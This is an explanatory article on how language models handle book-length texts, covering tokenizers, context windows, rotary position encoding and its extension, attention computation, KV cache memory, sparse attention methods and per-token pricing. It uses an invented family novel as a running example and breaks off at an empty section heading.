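# Long-context limits in language models and the reading of long fiction

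## How a language model reads a novel

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to summarise documents and answer questions about them. A few years ago, models could take in a chapter or two of a novel at once. Models in late 2026 can take in almost any novel whole, though they do not use all of it equally well. What a reader can learn from a model about a novel's characters, events and themes depends on how much text the model can take in at once, how much computation that text requires, and how reliably the model finds and combines passages far apart in the book.

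Novels put heavy demands on the last of these. Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025) chose them as test material for *Too Long, Didn't Model* because their structure is subtle and one part often depends on another more than a hundred thousand words back. An invented plot illustrates such a dependency.

In the third chapter of a fifty-chapter novel, Harriet Cole burns a letter in which her dying father forgives her brother Edwin an old debt and asks him to come home. Only the housemaid, Dorcas, sees the fire. In chapter 17 Dorcas leaves to get married and tells a neighbour that she once saw the old man's handwriting in the grate. In chapter 40 Edwin, back from abroad after many years, quarrels with Harriet over the sale of the house and shouts that their father died without a word to him. Harriet immediately gives up her share. Nobody in the scene mentions a letter. To a reader who has forgotten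 chapter 3, this is a family quarrel about money with a puzzling end, because the burned letter explains both Edwin's bitterness and Harriet's surrender.

### Tokens and the context window

A language model processes text in tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words break into several tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words.

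The ratio is rough because each model has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. For Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) gives 181,593 tokens, while *OWL* (2025), a study of how well models recall famous books, gives 204,441. A company can also change its tokenizer from one model to the next. Anthropic introduced a new one with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 that turns the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, the software developer Simon Willison reported about 30% more tokens than for its predecessor.

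The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the model trained on. A model may know a good deal about a famous novel such as *Little Women* from training without having any of it in the window, so a correct answer about the book is not evidence that the model read it there.

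The model's own output also takes up room in the window, including any reasoning it writes before the answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000 (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). When a text is too long, recent Claude models return an error, while some chat interfaces drop the oldest text to make room for the new. In a conversation that had worked through the Cole novel, Harriet's letter would be among the first things dropped.

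### How long novels are

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) describes NoCha, a reading test based on 67 books, of which 63 were published in 2023 or 2024 and four are classics. The books average 98,587 words, or 127,324 tokens. The shortest, a novella by Tessa Bailey, has 49,156 tokens, and the longest, Matt Dinniman's fantasy *The Eye of the Bedlam Bride*, has 336,288. Google's 2024 developer guide *Long context* gives a similar figure, equating a million tokens with eight English novels of ordinary length, or 125,000 tokens each.

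Hamilton and colleagues compared the lengths of ten well-known novels with context windows of 8,000, 32,000, 128,000 and one million tokens. From shortest to longest, the novels are Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*, *Anne of Green Gables*, Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, *Little Women*, George Eliot's *Adam Bede*, Joyce's *Ulysses*, *Anna Karenina*, *The Count of Monte Cristo* and *War and Peace*. The table gives lengths for five of them. The counts for *Anne of Green Gables* and *Little Women* come from Karpinska and colleagues, and those for *A Tale of Two Cities* from *OWL*. The word counts for the two longest come from *Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law* (2025), a study of how vocabulary grows with the length of a text. Their token counts are estimates based on NoCha's average of 1.3 tokens per word.

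| Novel | Words | Tokens | Share of a one-million-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anne of Green Gables* | 102,366 | 129,908 | 13% |
| *A Tale of Two Cities* | 135,622 | 204,441 | 20% |
| *Little Women* | 185,930 | 235,118 | 24% |
| *Ulysses* | 265,191 | about 345,000 | 34% |
| *War and Peace* | 566,051 | about 736,000 | 74% |

*Anne of Green Gables*, a children's book of ordinary length, is about 1,900 tokens too long for a 128,000-token context window, even without a question about it. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, had a window of that size. Karpinska and colleagues could test it on only 617 of their 1,001 items because the others concerned books that did not fit.

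Million-token windows have since become common, and all four current models in the October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* have one. Such a window can hold several copies of any book in NoCha, though only just for the longest. *War and Peace* is a borderline case that fits with Anthropic's older tokenizer but not with its newer one. According to the May 2026 edition of *Models overview*, a million tokens correspond to about 750,000 words on the older tokenizer and about 555,000 on the newer one, which is some 11,000 words too few for the novel. The gap is wider in characters. The novel's text file in a Stanford directory of long novels is 3.1 megabytes, or roughly three million characters, and a million of the newer tokens cover about 2.5 million. Samuel Richardson's *Clarissa*, at about 969,000 words according to Mental Floss' *The Quick 10*, is too long for the window with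 either tokenizer.

### From the first page to the answer

A language model given a novel and a question processes every token of both before it writes the first token of its answer. Users notice a pause, and Google warns developers that the pause is generally longer for longer prompts.

During that pause the model turns each token into a long list of numbers that represents the token's meaning in context. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises them. Much of the revision happens through attention, in which the model weighs earlier tokens and draws information from them. For example, when Harriet resolves in chapter 3 that the letter must never reach "him", attention can give a high weight to the name "Edwin" a few lines earlier and add information about Edwin to the list for "him". Higher layers use the information that lower layers have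 gathered, so the list for a mention of Harriet in chapter 17 may include information about what she did in chapter 3, and the list for a mention in chapter 40 may include information from both chapters.

Attention in these models lets a token draw on earlier text but not later text. When the model processes the burning of the letter, it cannot use the quarrel, or the question if that comes at the end of the prompt. Only the novelist's own emphasis, if there is any, marks the scene as important. The link has to form later, when the model reaches the quarrel or the question, or writes the answer. A first-time reader is in a similar position, but can turn back to chapter 3 and reread it with the quarrel in mind. A model goes through the book once, unless someone supplies the text a second time.

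On the other hand, the model loses none of the wording. A store called the KV cache holds its results for every token it has processed, and the model consults this store at each step as it writes. By chapter 40, a human reader has forgotten the sentences of chapter 3 and may remember only that Harriet burned something of Edwin's, while the model can still draw on the whole scene.

A model may not use a passage even when it can reach it, as the proportions suggest. In the forty novels that Hamilton and colleagues tested, the average chapter has 2,845 words, or 3,696 tokens. A novel of fifty such chapters has about 185,000 tokens, and the 36 chapters between the burning and the quarrel make up some 133,000 of them, more than an average book in NoCha. The burning might take up a hundred. It contributes to the answer only if the model gives those hundred tokens enough attention, and the two scenes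 share few words that could direct attention there, because nobody mentions a letter during the quarrel.

### What counts as a coherent reading

In a coherent reading, the model's account of who the characters are, where they are, what has happened and why, and what the book is about stays correct and consistent from the first chapter to the last.

A reader of the Cole novel must keep several kinds of record. The letter exists at first and later does not. Edwin is abroad in chapter 3 and in the house in chapter 40. Dorcas knows about the fire but Edwin does not, and the quarrel makes sense only to a reader who keeps track of what each of them knows. If Harriet has married in the meantime and the narrator now calls her Mrs Lyle, the reader must also recognise her under the new name. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) treats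 this kind of record, which the reader revises as the story unfolds, as a requirement for understanding language. Entity tracking means keeping up to date on who or what is where, and in what condition.

A model can answer one question about a novel correctly and contradict that answer in another. It might correctly answer that Harriet burned the letter, but answer a different question by placing the letter in Edwin's desk. Together, the answers show that the model has no stable account of the story.

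Places, events and the passage of time are the easiest parts of this definition to test. Hamilton and colleagues ask a model for a one-sentence summary of each chapter, the last known location of every character, and the amount of time that passes in the story. Because an answer key from human readers would have been expensive to produce for forty novels, they have the model do the same tasks chapter by chapter, combine the results, and measure how far its answers for the whole book differ from them. This method shows how length affects a model's answers but not whether those answers are correct. A model that misread every chapter in the same way both times would score well.

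Testing whether a model is correct about a novel, including the reasons behind events, requires someone who has read the book. Karpinska and colleagues asked readers to write pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same point in a novel. For the Cole novel, a pair might be "Edwin believes his father never forgave him because Harriet destroyed the letter" and the same claim with Dorcas in place of Harriet. A model gets credit only if it labels both claims correctly. Readers rarely disagree about such claims. New annotators who knew the books checked 152 of them and gave 148 the original label.

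The pairs also differ in how much of the book a reader needs to judge them, which annotators recorded for 121 pairs. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of these and a single continuous passage for 39.7%, while 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book. For example, a reader can tell who put the letter in the fire from a sentence or two, but needs at least chapters 3 and 40 to understand why Harriet gives up the house.

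Themes are the hardest part to test, because good readers differ over them. Such claims caused trouble even in NoCha, where two of the researchers reviewed every pair and settled those that looked subjective. One remaining claim describes a ghost in Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* as benevolent. The novel does not state this, but the ghost plays music to cheer the heroine up and tries to protect her from an evil spirit, so the reader marked the claim true. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, marked it false on the ground that the text gave too little information to decide. Whether the Cole novel is about forgiveness or property is a much more open question, and no answer key could settle it. A test can still catch an interpretation that contradicts the plot, such as one that assumes the father never forgave his son.

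### Three ways to supply the book

Full-text reading puts the entire novel in one prompt, so the burning and the quarrel are both in the context window when the model answers the question. Retrieval searches the book for passages that match the question and gives the model only those, so the model sees the quarrel only if the search returns chapter 3. In chapter-by-chapter reading with notes, the model reads one chapter at a time and carries a written summary forward, so it can use the letter later only if its notes mention it.

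Retrieval and running summaries were adopted largely because early windows were small, most of them around 8,000 tokens. By 2024 Google was advising developers to start by putting the whole text into the window, but both methods are still used. *ArcANE* (2026), a test of how well models speak as a character at a given point in a book, supplies either the six passages that best match the question or summaries of the five most recent chapters. For a question about the Coles' quarrel, those summaries would go back no further than chapter 35.

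## What sets the size of a context window

The 8,000-token windows that made retrieval and running summaries necessary had two causes. Memory use and computation grow with the length of the text, and models often fail to connect passages separated by longer distances than occurred in their training texts. Better hardware eases the first problem, but it does not train a model to connect passages 100,000 tokens apart if its training texts were never that long. The second problem begins with the way models record the order of words.

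### How a model records order

In each attention layer, the model computes three lists of numbers from each token's list: a query, a key and a value. When it reaches "him" in chapter 3 of the Cole novel, it scores each earlier token by multiplying the query of "him" by that token's key, number by number, and adding up the products. It converts the scores into weights that sum to one and mixes the tokens' values in those proportions, so if "Edwin" has a high score, much of the mixture comes from "Edwin".

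The order of the tokens does not affect this arithmetic. Shuffling the tokens before "him" would leave each token's score and the resulting mixture unchanged, so a single layer could not distinguish "Harriet forgave Edwin" from "Edwin forgave Harriet". Because each token draws only on earlier text, a stack of layers gets some indirect information about order, but most designers add position explicitly. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a separate learned list of numbers for each of 1,024 positions and added it to the token there. This design sets a hard limit of 1,024 tokens, because later positions have no list.

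Most current models use rotary position encoding instead, which has no last position. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Sparse Attention*, worked with a typical example, the small open model Qwen3-4B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its queries and keys have 128 numbers each, which the encoding treats as 64 pairs. Each pair (x, y) is an arrow on a flat surface. For a token at position t, the model rotates the arrow by the angle tθ, where θ is a fixed angle per token, and the pair becomes

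(x cos tθ − y sin tθ, x sin tθ + y cos tθ).

Rotation changes an arrow's direction and keeps its length. Suppose a query arrow of length m points in direction a and a key arrow of length n points in direction b. Without rotation, this pair adds mn cos(a − b) to the score, which is largest when the arrows point the same way. With the query at position t and the key at position j, the directions become a + tθ and b + jθ, and the pair adds

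mn cos(a − b + (t − j)θ).

The positions now appear only as t − j, the distance between the two tokens. Adding a 5,000-token preface to the Cole novel would not change the rotation between "him" and "Edwin".

The 64 pairs turn at different speeds because an arrow points the same way again after a full turn, so one angle would not be enough to tell all positions apart. In Qwen3-4B, pair i, numbered from 0 to 63, turns by θ = 1,000,000^(−i/64) radians per token. Pair 0 turns 57 degrees with every token, so it distinguishes a word from its neighbour. Pair 63 needs about five million tokens for a full turn and changes noticeably only over many chapters.

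### Past the trained length

Qwen3-4B's training length is 32K tokens, about a quarter of an average novel. Using it on a 128K-token text requires stretching the window fourfold. The position-encoding formula still gives an angle at every distance, but some of those angles never occurred in training.

Pair 48, for example, turns 58 degrees over 32,000 tokens, so the model was trained only with this pair at angles between 0 and 58 degrees. For two passages 100,000 tokens apart, it turns 181 degrees, about half a circle. That reverses the sign of its contribution, so a query and key that match well now lower the score. Of the 64 pairs, 24 do not complete a turn within 32,000 tokens, and in a longer text all 24 reach angles that did not occur in training. The faster pairs already passed through every angle during training.

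Position interpolation, a method from 2023, divides every position by the stretch factor. With a factor of four, the passages 100,000 tokens apart count as 25,000 apart, and pair 48 turns 45 degrees, an angle the model saw in training. But the method also shrinks the distances between nearby words. Adjacent tokens count as a quarter of a token apart, so pair 0 turns 14 degrees between them instead of 57. The model needs some further training to adapt to the finer spacing.

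YaRN, a later method, treats the pairs differently according to speed. With its usual settings, the 24 pairs that complete fewer than one turn in 32,000 tokens rotate a quarter as far per token as before, as in position interpolation. The 24 fastest pairs, which complete more than 32 turns, keep their old angles, so adjacent words look the same as before. The 16 pairs in between get a blend of the two. YaRN also multiplies the scores by a constant, about 1.3 for a fourfold stretch, which sharpens the contrast between high and low scores.

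Wang and colleagues tested a much larger extension than fourfold, taking Qwen3-4B from 32K to a million tokens, about thirtyfold. They evaluated it on RULER, a set of artificial search and counting tasks scored out of 100. They report that the model scored 1.6 with YaRN and 40.0 with DCA, a method that cuts the text into chunks and renumbers positions so that every distance stays within the trained range.

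Their own method scored 60.5. For each token, it narrows the earlier text down to short lists of candidates and numbers each candidate by its place in the list. No list has more than 4,096 entries, so the model never has to handle a distance above 4,095, however long the text. In the Cole novel, the burning of the letter would lie at most 4,095 places from the quarrel, compared with 133,000 by the ordinary count. Candidates keep their order, but the skipped text between them gets no positions, so the numbering shows that the letter was burned before the quarrel but not how long before. Order is enough for most questions about a plot. The method was tested on a model with four billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a score of 60.5 is still far from reliable.

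Some newer models don't use rotation. According to the newsletter erogol, 69 of the 93 attention layers in Kimi K3, an open model with a million-token window from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, keep a running record in which older material gradually fades. The amount of fading roughly indicates how old the material is, so the designers had no rotation angles to rescale.

Even with perfect position encoding, attention is harder to focus in a longer text because the weights always sum to one. If a token in the burning scene gets a thousand times the weight of an average token, it receives about 3% of the total among 32,000 tokens, but only 0.8% among 128,000. Wang and colleagues describe this dilution as the remaining obstacle for models without explicit position encoding, and say sparse attention reduces it by dividing the weight among fewer tokens.

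### Why long training texts are scarce

The direct remedy is to train on texts as long as the window. This takes a lot of compute, and Wang and colleagues point out that suitable documents become scarcer as the target length rises. Most web pages run to no more than a few thousand tokens. Novels are among the longest coherent texts people write, and even they rarely come close to a million tokens.

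Developers can fill a training sequence by joining documents, but a sequence of eight unrelated novels teaches a model little about using text from far back in the sequence. Nothing in the fifth novel depends on the second, so a model that ignored everything before the current novel would predict the text just as well.

A single novel helps more, though less than its length suggests. Training rewards a model for predicting each next token, and the last few pages are usually enough for that. During the Coles' quarrel, the model can predict most of the words well from the previous paragraph. Chapter 3 improves its predictions at only a few points, such as the sentence where Harriet gives up her share. Connecting the two scenes would help the model predict perhaps a few dozen of the book's roughly 185,000 tokens.

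Developers therefore also construct tasks that require looking far back. Wang and colleagues included search and question-answering sequences in their training data, some with a single piece of evidence that the model had to find. Such tasks are easy to produce at any length, but they differ from the quarrel, where no question tells the reader to look for a letter. A model trained mostly on such tasks could become much better at finding passages than at noticing that one passage explains another.

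Reducing the computation that attention requires makes it more practical to train on longer sequences. In ordinary attention, computation grows with the square of the sequence length. The American company Subquadratic uses a form of sparse attention in which computation grows in proportion to length, and says that it trained its model SubQ Savant directly on sequences of several million tokens (*Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*, 2026).

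### Advertised, trained and reliable length

The context window a maker advertises is the most text the service accepts, which can be much longer than the sequences the model trained on. For example, the owner of the stretched Qwen3-4B could truthfully advertise a million-token window, although the model trained on 32K-token sequences and failed almost every task at a million tokens.

A model's reliable length is the length up to which its answers stay about as good as on short texts. It has to be measured by testing, and it depends on the task, since a model may be able to find a sentence in a text that is too long for it to explain a character's motives. *Needle Threading* (Roberts et al., 2025) tested 17 leading models of the time on retrieval tasks in texts of up to nearly a million tokens. For many of them, accuracy fell as the text grew, and the effective limit was well below the length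 they supported.

Those models date from 2024, but newer models still have the problem. In the mid-2026 edition of its guide to context windows, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls "context rot". According to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026), most leading models begin to degrade at no more than a few hundred thousand tokens. By that rule of thumb, an average novel is inside the reliable range, *Ulysses* is near its edge and *War and Peace* is outside it.

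### When a book does not fit

Claude models reject a book that is longer than the window. If a book almost fills the window, the model's reasoning and answer have to fit in the space that is left. Suppose a text takes 950,000 tokens of a million-token window and the user allows up to 128,000 tokens of output. Older Claude models reject this request. Claude models since version 4.5 accept it and stop writing when the window is full, after 50,000 tokens. If the model reasons at length first, it could run out of room before it writes any answer.

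A long conversation about one book uses up the window in the same way. According to Anthropic, recent Claude models keep their reasoning from earlier questions in the window by default. With a book of 900,000 tokens, ten questions that each take 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer would fill the remaining 100,000. For this case Anthropic offers compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. Since the novel came first, the summary would replace it. Later answers about Harriet would then depend on whether the summary mentions the letter, and the user might not notice the change.

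Chat applications may also handle less text than the models behind them. Android Authority reports that Google's servers can handle a million tokens, but that the Gemini chatbot starts to lose earlier parts of the conversation before a session reaches that length. Some users found the full window in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. A reader who pastes a long novel into a chat and gets vague answers about its opening may have run into this limit.

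### Window sizes at the end of 2026

The leading models now have context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 with a window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has the same window and input limit as GPT-6 Astra and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens (TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026)). Google's Gemini 4 Argon can write up to 1,048,576 tokens, but its input, reasoning and output share one window of about that size, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (杨 (2026), *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*).

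Smaller companies offer much larger windows. SubQ Savant, released on 2 December 2026, takes four million tokens and scores 92.6% on RULER at that length. The American start-up Mirendil (2026) says that its model Fern holds up to ten million. Mirendil expresses that capacity in days of work by an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks in many steps and keeps a record of them in its window. The start-up Refiant launched its Protea models in July, also with a ten-million-token window.

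The table converts these sizes into novels, using the average length of a book in NoCha and the token estimate for *War and Peace*. For Claude Fable 5.2, it instead uses Anthropic's word count for the newer tokenizer. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it counts only the 922,000 tokens allowed as input.

| Model | Window in tokens | Average novels | Copies of *War and Peace* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 5 | 0 |
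| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,048,576 | 8 | 1 |
| SubQ Savant | 4,000,000 | 31 | 5 |
| Fern | 10,000,000 | 78 | 13 |

These are estimates, because the companies use different tokenizers. Roberts and colleagues warn against comparing token counts across tokenizers. The windows of Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon are almost equal in tokens, and the three-novel difference in what they hold comes mostly from the tokenizer.

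A context window above a million tokens rarely matters for a single novel, but it is useful for a series. Savant's window would hold eleven books as long as *The Eye of the Bedlam Bride*, which is one volume of a longer story.

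## What it costs to attend to a whole book

A novel that fits in the context window can still take a lot of computation to process, because ordinary attention compares each token with every token before it. Developers have reduced this computation mainly by letting the model skip most of the book at each step, which does no harm as long as the skipped parts aren't relevant to the question.

### One step of attention

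An attention layer runs the calculation from the previous section many times in parallel, each time with different queries, keys and values. Each parallel copy is called a head. If q is the query of "him" in chapter 3 of the Cole novel, and kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of an earlier token j, that token's score is:

sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

The product of query and key, q · kⱼ, is called a dot product, and d is the length of the lists. A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights:

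wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ. Technical papers write the outputs for all tokens at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are tables with one row per token.

Suppose the only earlier tokens were "Edwin", "letter" and "the", with dot products of 45, 23 and 0. The lists have 128 numbers, so the head divides by √128, or about 11.3, and gets scores of roughly 4, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by the total of 63 gives weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The output for "him" is therefore mostly information from "Edwin", with a little from "letter". Without the division by √128, "Edwin" would outweigh "letter" by more than a billion to one, and the head could rarely mix information from several tokens.

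### Reading the book and writing the answer

Each token in a novel is scored against itself and every token before it, so a text of n tokens takes about n²/2 scores per head. An average novel of 130,000 tokens takes 8.45 billion, and a text five times as long takes 211 billion, or 25 times as many. Qwen3-4B, the small open model from the previous section, has 32 query heads in each of its 36 layers, so it computes 9.7 trillion scores to read one average novel.

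FlashAttention, the standard software for computing attention, saves a great deal of memory by never storing the whole table of scores. But it still computes every score, as Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues point out in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*.

Attention takes up more of the reading time as texts get longer, because the other work in each layer grows only in proportion to the text. Wang and Wang (2026), in *HieraSparse*, put attention's share at 50% for 64,000 tokens and 80% for 192,000. For an average novel, whose length falls between the two, the share is roughly two thirds.

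Writing an answer takes much less computation than reading the book because the model has already stored the book's keys and values. For each new token, each head only has to score one query against 130,000 keys. An answer of 500 tokens adds about 65 million comparisons per head, less than 1% of the number needed to read the book. But the model can process the book's tokens in parallel, while it has to finish each token of the answer before starting the next. It goes through the stored keys and values again for each one.

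### The memory one novel takes up

The size of the KV cache follows from the design of the model:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

In Qwen3-4B, four query heads share each set of keys and values, so a layer has 8 KV heads instead of 32. With 36 layers, a head dimension of 128 and the usual two bytes per number, the model stores 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token, where the first 2 counts one key and one value. A million tokens take 147 billion bytes, or 137 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes), which matches the figure Wang and colleagues give. An average novel takes 19.2 GB, or 17.9 GiB. That is more than twice the size of the model (7.5 GiB) and about 35,000 times the size of the novel's text file.

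The table applies the same arithmetic to four other open models. The Llama figure follows from the 16 GiB that Wang and Wang report for its full window. The last three figures come from *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention* (Ham, Bae and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for a novel of 130,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
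| Qwen3-4B | 147 KB | 19.2 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 131 KB | 17.0 GB |
| MiniMax-M3 | 123 KB | 16.0 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 90 KB | 11.7 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70 KB | 9.1 GB |

The last three models have hundreds of billions of parameters, yet they store less per token than the two small ones. In each layer, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 keep one short list of numbers per token and rebuild the keys and values of all heads from it when needed. This saves memory but requires more computation.

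Memory matters to the company running the model because every open conversation needs its own cache. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HiSparse*, ran GLM-5.1 on a machine with eight H200s, data-centre GPUs with 141 GB of memory each. Loading the model left about 240 GB for caches, enough for about 60 simultaneous conversations with 32,000 tokens of input each. They calculated that only about 15 would fit with 128,000 tokens each. A reader asking about one novel of that length would take up about a fifteenth of the cache space until the answer was complete.

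### Skipping most of the book

The simplest way to reduce the number of comparisons and the size of the cache is to let some layers look back only a short distance. In a model with local and global layers, a token in a local layer attends to the last few thousand tokens, and a token in a global layer attends to the whole text. Google's Gemma models use this kind of local attention. Suppose five layers in six are local and look back 4,096 tokens, slightly more than an average chapter. For one novel, both the comparisons and the cache shrink to about a fifth. The global layers still compare every pair of tokens, so the reduction cannot exceed a factor of six, however long the text. During the Coles' quarrel in chapter 40, only the global layers could attend directly to chapter 3, because local layers exclude distant passages regardless of their content.

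DeepSeek Sparse Attention, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, instead selects earlier tokens by their content. As Ham and colleagues describe it, each token gets a short extra list of numbers, its index key. When the model processes a new token, the layer scores that token against the index keys of all earlier tokens, keeps the 2,048 with the highest scores and applies ordinary attention only to those. In an average novel, 2,048 tokens are 1.6% of the text, or about half a chapter. In DeepSeek-V3.2, the index keys use about a ninth as much memory as the cache, so scanning them takes much less work than attending to every earlier token in full.

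The scan still covers the whole book for every token, so the total computation still grows with the square of the book's length. Ham and colleagues find that, for long texts, the scan accounts for most of the attention layer's computation and memory traffic. Ramirez and colleagues, whose company Subquadratic sells a competing method, estimate that the scan takes more computation than the attention it serves beyond about 52,000 tokens, less than half a novel. Newer models reduce the work of scanning. GLM-5.2 runs the scan about once every four layers and reuses the result in between. MiniMax-M3 scores blocks of 128 tokens instead of single tokens.

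These models cannot discard the tokens they do not select. Each scan makes its own selection and every new token triggers new selections, so the model may next need a sentence it has just skipped. The full cache must stay available, and selection reduces only how much of it the model reads. But Xie and colleagues found that successive selections overlap heavily. In one trace from a long-document test, a small, fast store with room for twice the selection already held 87% of the tokens the model picked next. Their system, HiSparse, therefore keeps the book's cache in cheaper main memory and fetches missing entries when a layer needs them. This does not change the model's answers, and on long texts it let the machine generate up to 4.7 times as much text per second.

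DeepSeek's next generation shrinks the cache itself. DeepSeek (2026) describes two schemes that take turns in the layers of DeepSeek-V4:

- Compressed Sparse Attention merges the keys and values of a few neighbouring tokens into one entry. It then scans and selects among these entries, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does among single tokens.
- Heavily Compressed Attention merges far more tokens into each entry, then attends to all the entries without selecting.

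The merged entry is a mixture with learned weights, so a name can get more weight than a comma. Both schemes also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed.

Suppose the lighter compression merges every four tokens into one entry and the heavier one merges every 128. A novel of 130,000 tokens then becomes 32,500 entries in one kind of layer and about a thousand in the other. The burning of Harriet's letter, at about a hundred tokens, would take up some 25 entries under the lighter compression and perhaps a single entry under the heavier one. One entry can plausibly record that a letter burned, but it can hold little of what the father wrote.

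DeepSeek reports that at a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the computation per generated token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs. The smaller V4 model needs 10% and 7%. Part of the memory saving comes from storing most numbers in one byte instead of two. If the 10% figure for the larger model also holds at shorter lengths, its cache for an average novel takes up less than 1 GB. Ramirez and colleagues correctly object that both schemes remain quadratic. Merging divides the number of comparisons by a fixed factor, so a text five times as long still needs 25 times as many. For a single novel, however, the fixed factor matters more than the growth.

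Recursive Sparse Attention, the method with which Wang and colleagues stretched Qwen3-4B to a million tokens, avoids the full scan. It builds a tree over the cache. Every 16 consecutive tokens share a node, whose key and value summarise them, and every 16 nodes share a higher node. An average novel has 8,125 nodes on the lower level and 508 on the upper one. To process a token, a layer proceeds as follows:

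1. It scores all 508 upper nodes and opens the best 256, which exposes up to 4,096 lower nodes.
2. It scores these and again opens the best 256, which exposes up to 4,096 exact tokens.
3. It attends to those tokens and to the summaries of all the nodes it left closed.

The layer scores about 8,700 entries instead of 130,000. A text 16 times as long adds only one level to the tree. The summaries let every part of the book contribute something, if only in approximate form. Wang and colleagues also trained a version without summaries, which averaged 70.4 on the RULER tasks between 131K and a million tokens, compared with 72.3 for the version with them, so most of the accuracy came from the exact tokens.

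The tree can also miss a relevant passage. The burning of the letter lies within one or two upper nodes, each covering 256 tokens. If the summary of that stretch scores poorly for the quarrel, the layer never compares the quarrel with the individual words in it. With one novel, the risk at this first step is modest because the layer opens half of the upper nodes. At a million tokens the risk is greater, because the layer opens only 256 of about 3,900.

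Subquadratic makes the strongest claim, about the method it uses in SubQ Savant. Ramirez and colleagues state that selecting, fetching and attending all take time in proportion to the length of the text. They do not disclose how the selection works, so outsiders can judge it only by its results. When they measured one attention layer, going from 128K to a million tokens multiplied the computation of ordinary attention by 64 and that of their method by 8. For a text as long as one novel, their method needed an eighth of the ordinary computation. Subquadratic says that the newer version in Savant needs a twenty-third at that length and a 575th at four million tokens.

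### How long it takes and what it costs

Wang and colleagues timed Qwen3-4B on a single H200 GPU. With ordinary attention, the model took 1.46 seconds to read 32K tokens and 257 seconds to read 524K, about four novels. Fitting a curve with linear and quadratic terms to these two points gives an estimate of roughly 18 seconds for one novel. Recursive Sparse Attention cut the time for the longer text to 80 seconds, but it was slightly slower than ordinary attention on the shorter one because managing the tree takes time.

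Ordinary attention took 8.6 milliseconds to write each token with 131K tokens in the window and 23.4 milliseconds with 524K. The tree took about 6.1 milliseconds at both lengths. With a 131K-token novel in the window, a model would take 86 seconds to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer using ordinary attention, and 61 seconds using the tree.

Commercial services run much larger models on many GPUs, so their times differ. Subquadratic reports that Savant begins its answer 10.28 seconds after receiving a million tokens and 45 seconds after receiving four million. At a proportional rate, it would begin one or two seconds after receiving a novel.

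Customers pay by the token, and the price falls sharply if the provider has kept the KV cache from an earlier question about the same book. The model then processes only the new question. The list *Model prices*, which its author checked against the providers' pages on 10 November 2026, gives $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $1 per million cached ones. Willison gives $4 and $0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon from 1 December. The table shows the input costs for an average novel, assuming 130,000 tokens for every model.

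| Model | First question | Each later question, book cached | Ten questions, book cached | Ten questions, no caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.30 | $0.13 | $2.47 | $13.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.26 | $0.013 | $0.38 | $2.60 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.13 | $0.007 | $0.19 | $1.30 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $0.52 | $0.026 | $0.75 | $5.20 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $0.20 | $0.010 | $0.28 | $1.95 |

Some providers also charge for initially storing the cache. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed this rate for GPT-5.6 at 25% above the ordinary input price. If the same rule applies to GPT-6 Astra, the first question costs about $1.63.

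The model's output can cost more than the cached novel. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer cost $0.50, almost four times the price of the cached novel. For prompts above 272K tokens, OpenAI also doubles Astra's input price to $20 per million, so a first reading of *Ulysses* costs about $6.90 and one of *War and Peace* about $14.70.

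Caching works only if the prompt begins in exactly the same way each time. A token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so putting a new question before the novel changes them for the entire book, and the model must process it all again. If the question comes after the novel, the cache can be reused, but the model processes the novel without knowing the question.

### What selection can lose

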